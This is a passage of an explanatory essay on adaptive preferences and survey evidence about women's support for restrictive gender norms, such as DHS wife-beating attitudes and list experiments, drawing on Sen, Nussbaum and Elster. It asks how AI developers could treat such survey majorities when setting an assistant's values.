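# Adaptive preferences and women's support for restrictive gender norms as evidence for AI values

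## The question and the ideas behind it

An adaptive preference is one shaped by a lack of options or a subordinate position, as when a person wants little because little was ever available. Philosophers and economists disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with such preferences. Much of the disagreement concerns women, because in some surveys a large share of them, at times a majority, agree with rules that restrict women. Development agencies have long had to decide how to treat those answers. Companies that build AI systems now face the same problem, since people ask these systems about marriage, work and family, and developers sometimes use surveys to help decide what a good reply would be.

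In an imaginary country, a polling organisation asks a representative sample of 1,000 women whether a wife should have her husband's permission before she takes paid work. Of these, 600 agree and 400 disagree. The law leaves the matter to the couple. A company is about to release an AI assistant there, and its staff must decide what the assistant should say when the subject comes up. A student may want to know what women in the country think. A married woman may ask whether she needs her husband's agreement to accept a job at a clinic. A husband may want help with a message telling his wife to turn the job down.

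The assistant can easily answer the student's question. It can report that 60 per cent of the women agreed, and that sampling error could move the figure by about three percentage points either way, which still leaves a majority. The wife's question is harder because she wants to know what she should do. The 600 answers are relevant to that only if a further argument connects what most women say with what the assistant should tell her.

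### Preferences, norms and targets

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* distinguishes two ways economists have used the word "preference". For Paul Samuelson, a preference was whatever a person's choices revealed. For Gary Becker and Amartya Sen, it is a state of mind that, together with the person's beliefs, helps to explain those choices. The psychological sense matters here because a wife who never applies for a job may want one badly but see no way of getting it, and her behaviour alone would not show this.

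A restrictive gender norm is a shared rule of behavior that limits what women may do, own or decide, or that permits harm to them for breaking it. The permission rule in the invented country counts as one even if no husband there ever refuses, because it lets husbands decide.

Endorsement means a person's stated agreement with a norm, whatever the reason for it. The pollster counted 600 endorsements, which can differ from preferences, since a woman can say that wives should ask and still wish that she didn't have to. She may also be thinking mostly of other people. A retired widow who agrees with the rule isn't affected by it herself, so she is expressing an external preference, meaning a preference about how others should live or be treated. The question put to the 1,000 women was about wives in general, so every "agree" is partly a preference about how other women should live, including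 the 400 who disagreed.

An AI target is the standard of behaviour that developers train an AI system towards or test it against. There are several things it could be. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six, and they come apart quickly once the wife asks the assistant to help her apply to the clinic:

- If the target is her instructions, the assistant writes the application.
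- If it is her intentions, the assistant also works out what she meant but did not spell out, for instance that the clinic should not telephone the house.
- If it is her revealed preferences, the assistant goes by her past conduct, and if she has always consulted her husband it infers that she wants to do so again.
- If it is her informed preferences, the assistant tries to do what she would want if she were rational and knew the relevant facts, such as the pay, the hours and the law.
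- If it is her interests, the assistant does what is best for her, objectively speaking.
- If it is values, the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

A survey majority fits most naturally under values, as a record of what a society believes about right conduct. Gabriel argues that facts about what people do or believe cannot settle what an AI system ought to do, because people can be mistaken. He also raises two objections to using preferences as a guide, both of which bear directly on the permission rule. Some preferences concern other people's conduct and could restrict those people's freedom, and people who have had few opportunities may want less because they have adapted to having less.

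### Capabilities

Anyone who takes those complaints seriously needs a way to describe a woman's interests that doesn't rely on asking how content she is. The best-known proposal is the capabilities approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began and Nussbaum developed. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, suggested comparing people by their "basic capabilities", such as whether they can move about, get enough to eat and take part in the life of the community. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, used "functionings" for the living conditions a person can or cannot achieve and kept "capabilities" for the ability to achieve them. In an example from Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014), travelling is a functioning and the real opportunity to travel is the capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*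 (2011) describes someone who lives close to a polling station but risks bodily harm if she votes, so she lacks the capability to vote whatever her formal rights. In the invented country, two wives might both stay at home, one because she turned down the clinic to be with her children and the other because her husband won't let her take a job she wants. Their functionings are the same as far as paid work goes, but only the first wife has the capability to do it.

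Sen gave an example in 1979 of why asking the two women how satisfied they are would not be enough. A disabled man is cheerful, perhaps by temperament or perhaps because he expects a reward in the afterlife. He is as contented as anybody else, so a measure of contentment gives him no claim to help, even though he still cannot get around. On this argument, satisfaction reflects a person's "mental reaction" to his circumstances and misses what he is able to do in them. Income and goods are also inadequate measures, because people differ in what they can get out of them. Sen imagines a man who earns more and eats more than his neighbour but is worse nourished because he has a parasite and a fast metabolism. In the same lectures, he gives an example closer to the present subject, a contented person who is poor, overworked and ill, and whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has reconciled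 to his lot. He also includes the "tamed housewife" in a list of people who have learned to desire little. Sen still counts happiness among the things that make a life go well, and he treats what people desire as evidence of what they value, though hardship can distort it. He points out that a person can reasonably still value something they have learnt to be happy without.

Sen and Nussbaum disagree about how much to specify. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that every government should secure for every citizen, including the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. Sen has declined to fix a list and would let each society weigh capabilities through public reasoning; as early as 1979, he thought that any application of the idea would depend on the culture. Both think opportunity is what should be assessed. For Nussbaum, this is part of the answer to the charge that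 the approach is bossy, because a government that aims at capability does not have to push anyone into a job. On this view, the wife who prefers to be with her children is no worse off for never having worked at the clinic. But Nussbaum also argues that injustice can deform what people want for themselves, a claim that is more contentious than the rest of the approach.

### Five ways to arrive at "agree"

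The figure of 600 gives no clue to why any of the women agreed. At least five processes could lie behind the answer:

- Adaptation: she never had a realistic chance of work that her husband opposed, and she has come to want, or to think proper, what was open to her.
- Bargain: she keeps to the rule and speaks up for it in return for her husband's income, his protection or her standing as a good wife (sociologists call this a patriarchal bargain).
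- Conviction: she has a view of marriage, perhaps a religious one, and on that view the rule is right.
- Misjudged opinion: she privately rejects the rule, wrongly believes that most people around her support it, and gives the interviewer the answer she takes to be normal, a situation known as pluralistic ignorance.
- Convention: her family follows the rule because it expects other families to follow it, and she sees no sense in being the only wife who doesn't ask.

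Several of these may contribute to one woman's answer. For example, a mother of three may have left school at fourteen, live on her husband's wages, attend a congregation that teaches the rule, and assume that her sisters-in-law would be shocked if she broke it. She might not be able to tell an interviewer how much each of these contributes. The question may not even make sense if her faith is sincere and she shares it with the only people who would take her in if her marriage failed. So trying to sort the 600 women into five separate groups would probably be a mistake.

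Misjudged opinion and convention are easy to confuse because both involve beliefs about other people. A woman who misjudges opinion is wrong about what others think, and learning the truth might be enough to free her. Under a convention, her belief can be accurate. Every family in the street might know that the others dislike the rule and still follow it because none wants to be the first to stop.

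The processes also differ in what would change a woman's answer. A woman who has adapted might answer differently after some years with better options, and one who is keeping a bargain might do so once she had money of her own. A woman who supports the rule out of conviction may not change her answer in either case. The process behind the answers also affects what the headline number means. If 250 of the 600 privately reject the rule and misjudge their neighbours' views, at most 350 of the 1,000 women privately support it, and the company would have mistaken a minority view for a majority one. If all 600 are convinced, the published result is still 60 per cent, so developers looking at it could not tell the two cases apart.

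### Two ways to go wrong

Deference means treating a majority's stated view as settling what an AI system should say or do. In the invented case, a deferential developer has the assistant tell any married woman who mentions a job that she should get her husband's permission first. The assistant would say this even though the user may well be one of the 400.

Dismissive paternalism means disregarding what women say because one assumes they cannot judge their own interests. In this case, one of the 600 tells the assistant that she would like her husband's agreement before she accepts the clinic's offer, and asks how to raise it with him. The assistant tells her that she is only repeating what she was raised to believe, and offers a script for defying him.

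Nussbaum describes a similar pair of extremes in theories of social choice. She calls one "subjective welfarism", the position that all existing preferences count equally and that policy should add them up, and the other "platonism", the position that what people want is basically irrelevant to what is good. She respects the welfarist's reluctance to impose anything alien on people and the platonist's recognition of how often power and greed prevail over justice. She also thinks that hardly anyone now holds either position in pure form. But a developer can still defer to a majority without any theory of welfare, just by copying a poll result into the assistant's instructions. Her argument is about the principles a constitution should guarantee, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a conversation in which the assistant can ask the woman what she wants.

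People who have read about adaptive preferences are at risk of making the dismissive error, because the idea gives them a ready explanation for any answer an outsider finds strange. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns accepts that adaptive preferences are real but warns scholars against seeing them where they are absent. One mistake she lists is attributing to psychology what is really a constraint in the person's surroundings. A wife in the invented country may ask permission because her husband owns the only car and the clinic is thirty kilometres away. Her wishes may be the same as they would have been anywhere else.

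## What surveys find women endorse, and what the answers mean

The closest large-scale counterpart to the invented poll is a question about violence in the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). This long-running programme interviews nationally representative samples of women aged 15 to 49, and often men too, in low- and middle-income countries. The interviewer says, "Sometimes a husband is annoyed or angered by things which his wife does", and then asks, "In your opinion, is a husband justified in hitting or beating his wife" in each of five situations. *Factors associated with attitudes towards intimate partner violence against women* (Uthman, Lawoko and Moradi, 2009) reproduces a version in which the wife burns the food, argues with him, goes out without informing him, neglects the children or refuses to have sex with him. A woman who says yes to any of these endorses a restrictive gender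 norm.

The figure usually reported is the share of women who say yes to at least one of the five situations. A woman who accepts beating only when a wife neglects the children therefore counts the same as a woman who says yes to all five. Researchers also disagree about how to count undecided women. Uthman and colleagues counted women with no opinion as not accepting beating, while Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2026), in *Trends in the acceptability and prevalence of intimate partner violence*, counted a woman as accepting it unless she rejected it.

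### Where most women agree and where they don't

In Zambia's 2024 survey, 34 per cent of women said a husband is justified in beating his wife for at least one reason, according to Zambia Monitor's *One in three Zambian women, aged 15-49 justify wife-beating*. Twenty per cent accepted beating if she refuses sex, 18 per cent if she leaves the house without telling her husband and 16 per cent if she burns food. Among men, the figures were 10, 13 and 7 per cent.

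The widest comparison of women with men is by Sardinha and Nájera Catalán (2018), in *Attitudes towards domestic violence in 49 low- and middle-income countries*. They took the latest available survey for each country, from between 2005 and 2017. On average across the countries, 41 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men justified beating for at least one reason, and the women's share was higher than the men's in 36 of the 49. The averages conceal an enormous spread:

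| Country | Women justifying at least one reason | Men justifying at least one reason | Average number of reasons women accepted (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 92% | 66% | 3.57 |
| Timor-Leste | 86% | 81% | 2.85 |
| Afghanistan | 80% | 72% | 2.26 |
| Ethiopia | 68% | 45% | 2.26 |
| Rwanda | 56% | 25% | 1.68 |
| Gabon | 50% | 39% | 1.05 |
| India | 47% | 42% | 1.29 |
| Kenya | 20% | 36% | 0.46 |
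| Ukraine | 4% | 11% | 0.05 |
| Dominican Republic | 2% | 4% | 0.04 |

In 15 of the 49 countries, a majority of women accepted at least one reason. Thirteen of these are in sub-Saharan Africa, including Gabon at 50.2 per cent, and the other two are Afghanistan and Timor-Leste. No country in Latin America, the Caribbean, Europe or Central and West Asia had a majority of women who accepted a reason, although Azerbaijan came close at 49 per cent. In all six of the European and Central or West Asian countries, men were more accepting than women. Overall, a majority of men accepted at least one reason in seven countries.

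In the 15 countries where most women accepted at least one reason for beating, support for individual reasons was lower on average. Dividing the last column of the table by five gives the average share of women who accepted each reason. In Gabon that is 21 per cent, although half the women accepted at least one. The average passes 50 per cent in only two of the 49 countries, Guinea and Timor-Leste. Some reasons are much more widely accepted than others, so one or two may have had majority support in some of the other 13 countries. *Women in Some Sub-Saharan African Countries Are More Likely Than Men* (Hollander, 2005) summarises surveys from seven African countries around 2000. In general, women and men there were most willing to excuse beating when a wife had neglected the children or gone out without saying so, and least willing when she had burnt the food or refused sex.

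The figures would probably be higher if the DHS asked about infidelity, which Vartanova and colleagues note other research has found to be the most widely accepted justification in many places. But many of the levels in the table are probably higher than today's, because women's acceptance fell in 44 of the 47 countries where they could compare surveys, by 1.3 percentage points a year on average. Zambia's was 47 per cent in the 49-country study and 34 per cent in 2024.

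Newer figures may be slow to arrive. The United States cut its funding for the DHS programme in 2025, and the series that Our World in Data (2026) updated in July 2026 ends with surveys from 2024, though that could just be the normal delay between fieldwork and publication. Either way, a developer who looks up a country without a recent survey will find answers that women gave a decade or more ago, and cannot tell how many of those women would still give them.

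### Permission, obedience and other restrictions

The item about going out is the part of the standard DHS question closest to the invented permission rule. In *Measuring personal beliefs and perceived norms about intimate partner violence*, Tsai, Kakuhikire and colleagues (2017) surveyed a rural parish in Uganda and asked about a wife who goes out without telling her husband "or asking his permission". Of the men and women who heard that wording, 23 per cent agreed that he would be justified in hitting her. In Bangladesh, the 2007 survey replaced the item about burnt food with one about a wife who "does not obey elders in the family". Yount, Halim and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey Experiment of Women's Attitudes About Intimate Partner Violence Against Women*, put the Bangladeshi questions to women in six villages. Disobeying elders was the only one of the five reasons that a majority accepted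 as justification, at 57 per cent.

Both items are about the punishment, though, and a woman can reject the punishment while accepting the rule. She may think that a wife should ask before going out but that her husband is wrong to hit her if she doesn't. A low DHS figure is therefore weak evidence that women reject the restriction itself. A high figure is better evidence that they accept it, since a woman who approves of a beating for breaking a rule probably sees some value in the rule.

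The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes a broader measure, the Gender Social Norms Index, which draws on the World Values Survey and covers politics, education and work as well as violence. UNDP's *A Decade of Stagnation* (2023) reports that almost nine in ten people hold at least one bias against women. Half think men make better political leaders, more than 40 per cent think men make better business executives, and 25 per cent think a man is justified in beating his wife.

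These headline figures combine men and women, but they still set some limits on how women could have answered. If women are half of the respondents, nearly eight in ten of them must hold a bias for the total to reach nine in ten, even if every man does. On beating, the share of women who agreed could be anything from zero to 50 per cent, which rules out a worldwide majority of women. On political leaders, the total of 50 per cent places no limit on the women's share. The nine-in-ten figure has the same weakness as the DHS headline, because one biased answer is enough to be included. And thinking that men make better executives is a belief about ability, which a woman can hold without wanting to keep other women out of the job.

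In some countries, most women do support some restrictive norms, but such majorities are far from universal. On paid work, the subject of the invented poll, a 60-country study found wide support among women for the freedom to take a job outside the home.

### What a woman may mean by "justified"

Although the DHS question includes the words "in your opinion", a woman could say yes either because she thinks a beating would be right or because she is describing how things are where she lives. In notes reproduced by Our World in Data, the data's producer warns against automatically treating a yes as approval of wife-beating and recommends reading it as a sign of how far society accepts the practice. If the producer is right, a figure of 60 per cent may reflect what the women think their village accepts, and their own views could be quite different.

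Researchers in rural Bangladesh studied this through cognitive interviews, in which the interviewer asks a survey question and then probes how the person understood it and why she answered as she did. In one exchange that Yount and colleagues quote, the interviewer asked a 40-year-old woman with four years of schooling whether a husband was right to beat his wife. She said yes, which is all a survey would have recorded, and explained, "Our society has set it up like this". The interviewer said she understood that about society and asked for the woman's own opinion. The woman answered, "No, it is not right."

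Another woman, in her late thirties and unable to read, asked the interviewer what the point was of giving her opinions, and whether she could do anything if she made a mistake and her husband beat her. Schuler, Yount and Lenzi (2012), in *Justification of Wife Beating in Rural Bangladesh*, report that a few women said their opinion did not matter. Both men and women often answered as though the question were about their own behaviour. Men were more likely than women to say their own attitudes matched the community's. Sato, Yount and Schuler (2015), in *Familial Power and Women's Contradictory Responses to Attitudinal Questions*, found that most of the women changed their answer at least once during an interview.

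A follow-up such as "but what is your opinion?" can suggest to a woman that her first answer was wrong, and a polite person might then give the opposite one, so the last answer may not be the true one. The interviews are stronger evidence that many of these women did not have a single settled answer. It is uncertain how common this is elsewhere. *Social norms and beliefs about gender based violence scale* raises the possibility that the switching between personal and community views had to do with the low literacy and restricted movement of women in rural Bangladesh in particular.

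*Justification of intimate partner violence in rural Bangladesh* (Schuler, Lenzi and Yount, 2011) also found that more people in interviews justified violence once the researchers supplied some context, which suggests that the standard question can undercount those who condone it. Yet most people also thought that the violence often went beyond what society allowed and that something should be done to stop it. A person can hold all of these views together, but the DHS question measures only whether they think violence can be justified.

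### The missing details in the question

A wife who "goes out without telling him" might be visiting friends or rushing to a sick parent, and the question leaves the respondent to imagine the circumstances. To test how much this matters, Yount and colleagues randomly assigned women to one of three versions and completed interviews with 496 of them. One version kept the DHS wording, one made clear that the wife had not meant to do wrong or had no real choice, and one had her break the rule wilfully.

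With the DHS wording, 67 per cent of women justified beating for at least one reason. The figure was 9 per cent when the wife was described as not at fault and 79 per cent when she was described as wilful. Because women were randomly assigned to hear one version, the wording almost certainly caused these differences. The differences also suggest that very few women thought a husband may hit his wife whenever a duty goes undone, and nobody justified it for all five unintended failings. A large majority thought he may hit her for at least one kind of deliberate defiance, which is still a harsh norm but a narrower one than the 67 per cent figure suggests.

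Tsai and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Uganda with 1,334 men and women, counting how many of five reasons each person accepted. The average was 1.26 with the DHS-style wording, 0.77 when the wife's lapse was unintentional and 2.74 when it was deliberate. Answers to the bare question were thus closer to those about a blameless wife in the Ugandan parish, whereas they were close to those about a wilful wife in the Bangladeshi villages. People in the two places seem to have imagined different situations. The studies differed in other ways (the Ugandan sample included men, and the scenarios weren't identical), but some of the difference between countries' scores could come from what respondents imagine when nobody tells them what the wife did.

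It isn't obvious which version a survey should use. Tsai and colleagues note that there is no criterion standard, meaning no independently known true level of support to check the wordings against. A developer who wants to know what women in a country think about violence in marriage would learn more from all three answers than from any one.

The Ugandan survey also addressed the confusion between personal and community views directly. For every scenario, people said whether they themselves agreed and how many others in their village would. With the DHS-style wording, 23 per cent personally accepted beating for going out without permission, while 34 per cent thought that more than half of the village accepted it. The two sets of answers were only moderately correlated (0.50), so people could tell their own opinion from the village's when asked.

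### Who is asking, and who is listening

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give survey answers that will make a good impression. A woman may want to impress her interviewer, her mother-in-law in the next room, or neighbours who might hear of her answers later. Survey teams therefore try to hold interviews in private. In the Ugandan study, interviewers learned to stop if anyone came within earshot. But privacy is difficult in a small house, and even in the carefully run Bangladeshi experiment, children under ten were present at about a tenth of the interviews.

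Answers also depend on the interviewer, though not necessarily on the interviewer's sex. Tsai and colleagues found no significant difference when the interviewer was of the respondent's own sex. But *Understanding Gender Differences in Acceptance of Intimate Partner Violence Against Women* (Kilgallen, Schaffnit and colleagues, 2025) cites research from India showing strong differences between interviewers on the wife-beating questions, which suggests that small differences in how interviewers behave can shift the answers. The order of questions can have a smaller effect. The Bangladeshi women who were first asked what their community thought about a wife who wilfully broke the rules were slightly more likely to say that they themselves thought wife-beating was justified, for two of the five reasons.

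Kilgallen and colleagues used this kind of bias to question the finding that women accept violence more than men do. They suspected that men understate their support. Men commit the violence, and in some places they know better than women that the law forbids it, so they have more reason to give an interviewer the respectable answer. To test this, the researchers interviewed 317 married couples in a Tanzanian town. Husbands and wives gave their own views separately, and each wife also said what she thought her husband believed.

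In their own answers, women were far more accepting of wife-beating than men were. Half of the women agreed that a man is justified in hitting a wife who argues with him, compared with 26 per cent of the men. For a wife who refuses sex, 29 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men agreed. According to the wives, however, 57 per cent of husbands agreed in the first case and 33 per cent in the second, which would make men more accepting than women. On a third statement, that a woman should tolerate beating to keep her family together, there was no significant difference between the sexes when men's views were taken from their wives' reports.

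Wives may not know what their husbands believe. Between 4 and 7 per cent said they did not know, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. Kilgallen and colleagues add that some wives may have avoided saying that their husbands support violence, for fear of being reprimanded, which would make the real male figure higher. Wives may also be mistaken. A woman who thinks beating is justified may assume that her husband agrees, and a woman who has been beaten may conclude that her husband thinks it justified when he had in fact lost his temper. The sample was also small, came from one community and over-represented men who could be found near home. The study gives good reason to doubt that women accept such violence more than men do, but much less reason to doubt the level of women's support, because the researchers took the women's own answers at face value and half of the women still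 agreed that a husband may hit a wife who argues.

### Asking without finding out who agrees

A list experiment gets around the wish to please by hiding each person's opinion from the interviewer. Suppose the polling organisation in the invented country goes back to its 1,000 women and randomly divides them into two groups of 500. One group hears four harmless statements, for example that bus fares are too high or that children should learn to swim. The other group hears the same four plus a fifth, that a wife should have her husband's permission before she takes paid work. Women in both groups say only how many of the statements they agree with.

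The groups are alike except by chance, so they should agree with the harmless statements at the same rate. If the short list gets an average count of 1.9 and the long list 2.3, the extra statement must account for the difference:

2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4

So about 40 per cent of the women hold the view. In the direct poll 60 per cent had agreed with it, so the list suggests that around 20 in every 100 told the interviewer something they didn't privately believe.

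Privacy comes at a price in precision, since each woman's answer now includes her opinions on buses and swimming, which are noise for this purpose. If individual counts typically vary by about one either side of the average (a standard deviation of 1), the standard error of the difference is:

√(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.063

The 95 per cent margin is about twice that, or 12 percentage points either way, so the true share could be from 28 to 52 per cent. The direct poll of the same 1,000 women had a margin of three points. The pollsters would need to interview nearly 17,000 women to reduce the list experiment's margin to three points.

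The method also assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how women respond to the other four, and that they report their count honestly. A woman who agrees with all five may give a lower number, because answering "five" would reveal that she agrees with the added statement. Designers try to avoid this by choosing the four harmless statements so that hardly anyone will agree with all of them or with none.

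Researchers have used list experiments to study support for female genital cutting, and Gibson and colleagues used one to study support for wife-beating in Ethiopia. According to Kilgallen and colleagues, 20 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men accepted violence when interviewers asked directly, compared with 26 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men in the list experiment. Neither difference between the sexes was statistically significant, as one would expect from such a noisy method, and the six-point rise among women may also be due to chance.

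If that rise is real, however, some Ethiopian women were hiding support for the norm, whereas the 40-year-old in Bangladesh had hidden her opposition to it. They could have been trying to please different people. A woman who worries about her husband or neighbours has a reason to sound more traditional than she is, and one facing an educated visitor with a questionnaire may have a reason to sound less traditional. Analysts can't allow for politeness by subtracting a standard number of points from a national figure, because in some places they would need to add points instead.

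## How deprivation changes what people want

Better wording and more privacy can bring a survey closer to what a woman thinks, but they leave open how she came to think it. One of the 600 women in the invented country may have badly wanted the clinic job at twenty-five. At forty, she may tell the pollster, quite sincerely, that a wife should ask her husband first. Adaptation could have taken her from one view to the other in four steps:

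1. An option closes. The clinic offers her a post and her husband refuses.
2. Wanting it hurts. She walks past the clinic most days and thinks about the wages and the company she would have had.
3. The want fades or reverses. She thinks about the job less, then decides that the hours would have been bad for the children, and in the end would turn the post down if the clinic offered it again.
4. She reports contentment. When people ask, she says that she likes being at home, and she means it.

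Even after the fourth step, she might not agree with the rule. She could be happy at home and still think that her husband had no right to decide. To agree with the rule, she also has to come to see his refusal as proper, which might ease her resentment just as losing interest in the job eased her disappointment. Adaptation therefore explains what she wants for herself more directly than it explains her views on how wives in general should behave, which is what the poll measured.

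### The fox and the grapes

The best-known account of the third step comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016) begins with the fable of a half-starved fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster criticises the kind of utilitarianism that judges a social arrangement by how far people get what they want. On such a theory, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he will never have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. A defence of the permission rule can be circular in the same way. The rule closes the job to a woman, she stops wanting it because she can't have it, and somebody then cites her lack of interest as a reason to keep the rule.

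Elster thinks the change happens outside the person's awareness, as when the fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to. The LibreTexts chapter explains that he sees it as a reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of wanting something while knowing that one can't get it. The fable is a slightly imperfect illustration because the fox also acquires a false belief about the grapes, and a person can adapt simply by ceasing to want something, without making any factual mistake.

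Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which a person tries to change her own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. Mongin (1991), in a critical study of Elster's work, quotes him as saying that people who adapt typically downgrade what they can't have, while people who plan tend to upgrade what they can. Suppose two wives lose the chance of the clinic job and take in sewing. One finds herself thinking that clinic work is dirty and beneath her. The other still thinks it is a good job, but she has decided to work at enjoying sewing. Elster regards only the first woman's preference as suspect, because the second has reflected on hers and chosen it.

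Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so it can't distinguish raising the value of sewing from lowering the value of the clinic. Asking the two women in a survey which job they preferred wouldn't reveal the difference either, since both would say sewing.

### Testing for a reversal

Elster also tentatively proposed a formal condition that an autonomous person's preferences should meet. In Mongin's account, the condition is that a change in her feasible set, the options actually open to her, should not reverse her strict preference between two options. The reason is that what a person can get shouldn't dictate what she would like.

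Write C for the clinic job, S for sewing at home, and "C > S" for "she strictly prefers the clinic job to sewing". The forty-year-old's history is then:

While the clinic job was open to her: C > S

After her husband refused: S > C

She fails the condition because her ranking reversed when her options changed. She would have passed if she had become indifferent between the clinic and sewing, because the condition rules out only a switch from one strict preference to its opposite. She would also have passed if she had taken up sewing but still preferred the clinic. Elster treats wanting something out of reach as a sign of autonomy, since it shows that the person's limited options haven't shaped that desire.

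Reopening the option can also help show whether someone has adapted or learned. According to Nussbaum, Elster distinguishes the two partly by whether the change in preference is likely to last. Someone who prefers the city while living there, but the country after moving there, has adapted and will probably switch again at the next move. If the husband relents and his wife finds that she wants the clinic job after all, her years of preferring sewing look like adaptation. But if she takes the job, discovers that she hates night shifts and goes back to sewing for good, her preference for sewing now comes from learning.

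Mongin argues that Elster's criteria conflict in one of Elster's own central examples, the Industrial Revolution. Once people could imagine a fairer industrial society, they thought less of the one they actually got, and their ranking of it against pre-industrial society reversed. Elster considers this a gain in autonomy, because people now wanted something better than anything on offer, but his condition forbids such reversals.

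The same thing could happen to a wife who would once have been glad to take a job with her husband's permission. She hears that wives in a neighbouring country need no permission, begins to find asking humiliating, and would now rather go without a job than ask. Elster's condition would count against her, although most people would say she now sees her situation more clearly. So a reversal shows that her options, or her idea of them, affected her preferences, but it doesn't show which of her two rankings to trust.

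The condition is also hard to apply to people who have never had the option. Mongin objects that it requires people to rank the same possibilities before and after a change, which would mean crediting pre-industrial workers with "a premonition of the society to come". A woman who grew up without hearing of a wife deciding for herself to take a job may have no earlier ranking to reverse. The pollster interviewed the 600 women only once, so the results contain no earlier ranking for any of them.

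### The widows near Calcutta

Sen is mainly concerned with people who have lived with a deprivation for so long that they may never have wanted anything else. He writes that what is practically possible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". A woman who has never wanted anything else does not go through the pain of giving up a want.

Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. It appears to be the survey published as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal 1949). In Nussbaum's report of Sen's figures, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. No widow chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially deprived in health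 and nutrition. Sen concluded that "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate" affects how much dissatisfaction people report, and that a utilitarian who adds up satisfaction treats this distorted measure as valid.

If widows really were in no better health than widowers, the self-reports were misleading about the two groups' relative health. A gap of 43 percentage points is too large to be due to chance unless the groups were very small. Anyone who had allocated medical care based on those answers would have given nearly all of it to the men.

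It is less clear that the widows had adapted. Nussbaum observes that the widowers could account for part of the gap, because men who were used to having a wife look after them may have felt unusually sorry for themselves once she was gone. The comparison also depends on how many widowers answered "indifferent", which Sen thought more subjective than "ill". Nussbaum gives only a combined figure for the two answers. If most of these men said "indifferent", the proportion who called themselves ill may have been nearly the same for widowers and widows.

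More mundane explanations are also possible. The famine may have killed the frailest widows before the survey began. Widows may have been younger on average than widowers, since wives were often younger than their husbands. Some may have felt that complaining to an official was pointless or improper, as a few of the women in rural Bangladesh felt about giving their opinions. The evidence that widows were worse off also concerns them as a group, whereas a firm test would compare each woman's answer with a doctor's examination of her. Hossain (2024), in *Widowhood and its Associated Vulnerabilities in India*, writes that widows living alone are still more vulnerable than widowers, and that both face food insecurity and abuse. This fits Sen's premise but can't confirm it for a Bengali district eighty years earlier.

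The survey was also about health, not wants or rules. A widow who said she was well may still have wanted more food, and we can't tell from her answer whether she approved of the customs that left widows with less. The example is therefore a good reason to be cautious about reported satisfaction, but only indirect evidence about why women endorse restrictive norms.

Other research on how common adaptation is has produced mixed results. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who reviewed the question in development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

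### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women without clean water

Nussbaum's cases come from conversations with women in India, some of whom had adapted more deeply than others. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She always thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that women had to put up with such things. She eventually left, and a loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, helped change her life. By the time Nussbaum wrote about her, she was helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

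Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were denied promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. None of this struck her as wrong. She saw it as the way things were and didn't waste energy wishing for something else.

In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards, they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When someone asked what had changed most, they answered together that they were cleaner now.

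Nussbaum describes two stages of awareness, in which a woman may first come to see her situation as bad and then come to see herself as a citizen with a right to something better. Vasanti had reached the first stage while she was still living with her husband, but Jayamma had reached neither, at least regarding her wages and her marriage.

The distinction matters for surveys because someone at Vasanti's stage might well have told a DHS interviewer that a husband is never justified in beating his wife. Vasanti put up with the violence without endorsing it, and Nussbaum wonders whether "preference" is the right word for her attitude. Jayamma would be more likely to answer "agree", but even she may have had no opinion about whether the kiln's wages were fair until somebody asked.

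As evidence, these cases have some of the same weaknesses as the surveys. The women in Andhra Pradesh were describing their earlier state of mind from memory, to a visitor interested in a programme that had helped them. They answered in unison, and their answer could have been sincere, polite or both. Their account is still plausible because they went on to make demands of the local government, which takes more effort than giving a visitor a polite answer.

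John Stuart Mill had made a related argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He compared women's acceptance of their position to that of feudal vassals, except that men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience. Mill wrote that a man wished for "not a forced slave but a willing one", and so men used the whole force of education to teach girls from their earliest years that a good woman submits. This mechanism differs from the fox's, and Elster sets aside desires that somebody else has deliberately induced, so the women Mill describes would not have adaptive preferences by his definition. Mill's account also gives a reason to distrust women's acceptance that Elster's lacks, because the people who taught women to submit gained from their submission.

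Critics may find the idea of adaptive preferences condescending, particularly when a foreign philosopher applies it to poor women in India. In response, Nussbaum cites the autobiography Jawaharlal Nehru wrote in a British prison. Nehru complained that Indians under British rule had accepted their place as natural and acquired "the mentality of a good country-house servant". He included himself in this diagnosis and used it to argue for independence. His example shows that people can identify adaptation in their own group, but it doesn't entitle outsiders to make that diagnosis for them.

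### What informed desire can add

Nussbaum objects to subjective welfarism because, on a purely subjective measure, there was nothing wrong with the wages at Jayamma's kiln. She also objects to platonism because it would give no weight to how the women in Andhra Pradesh felt about the improvements in their village.

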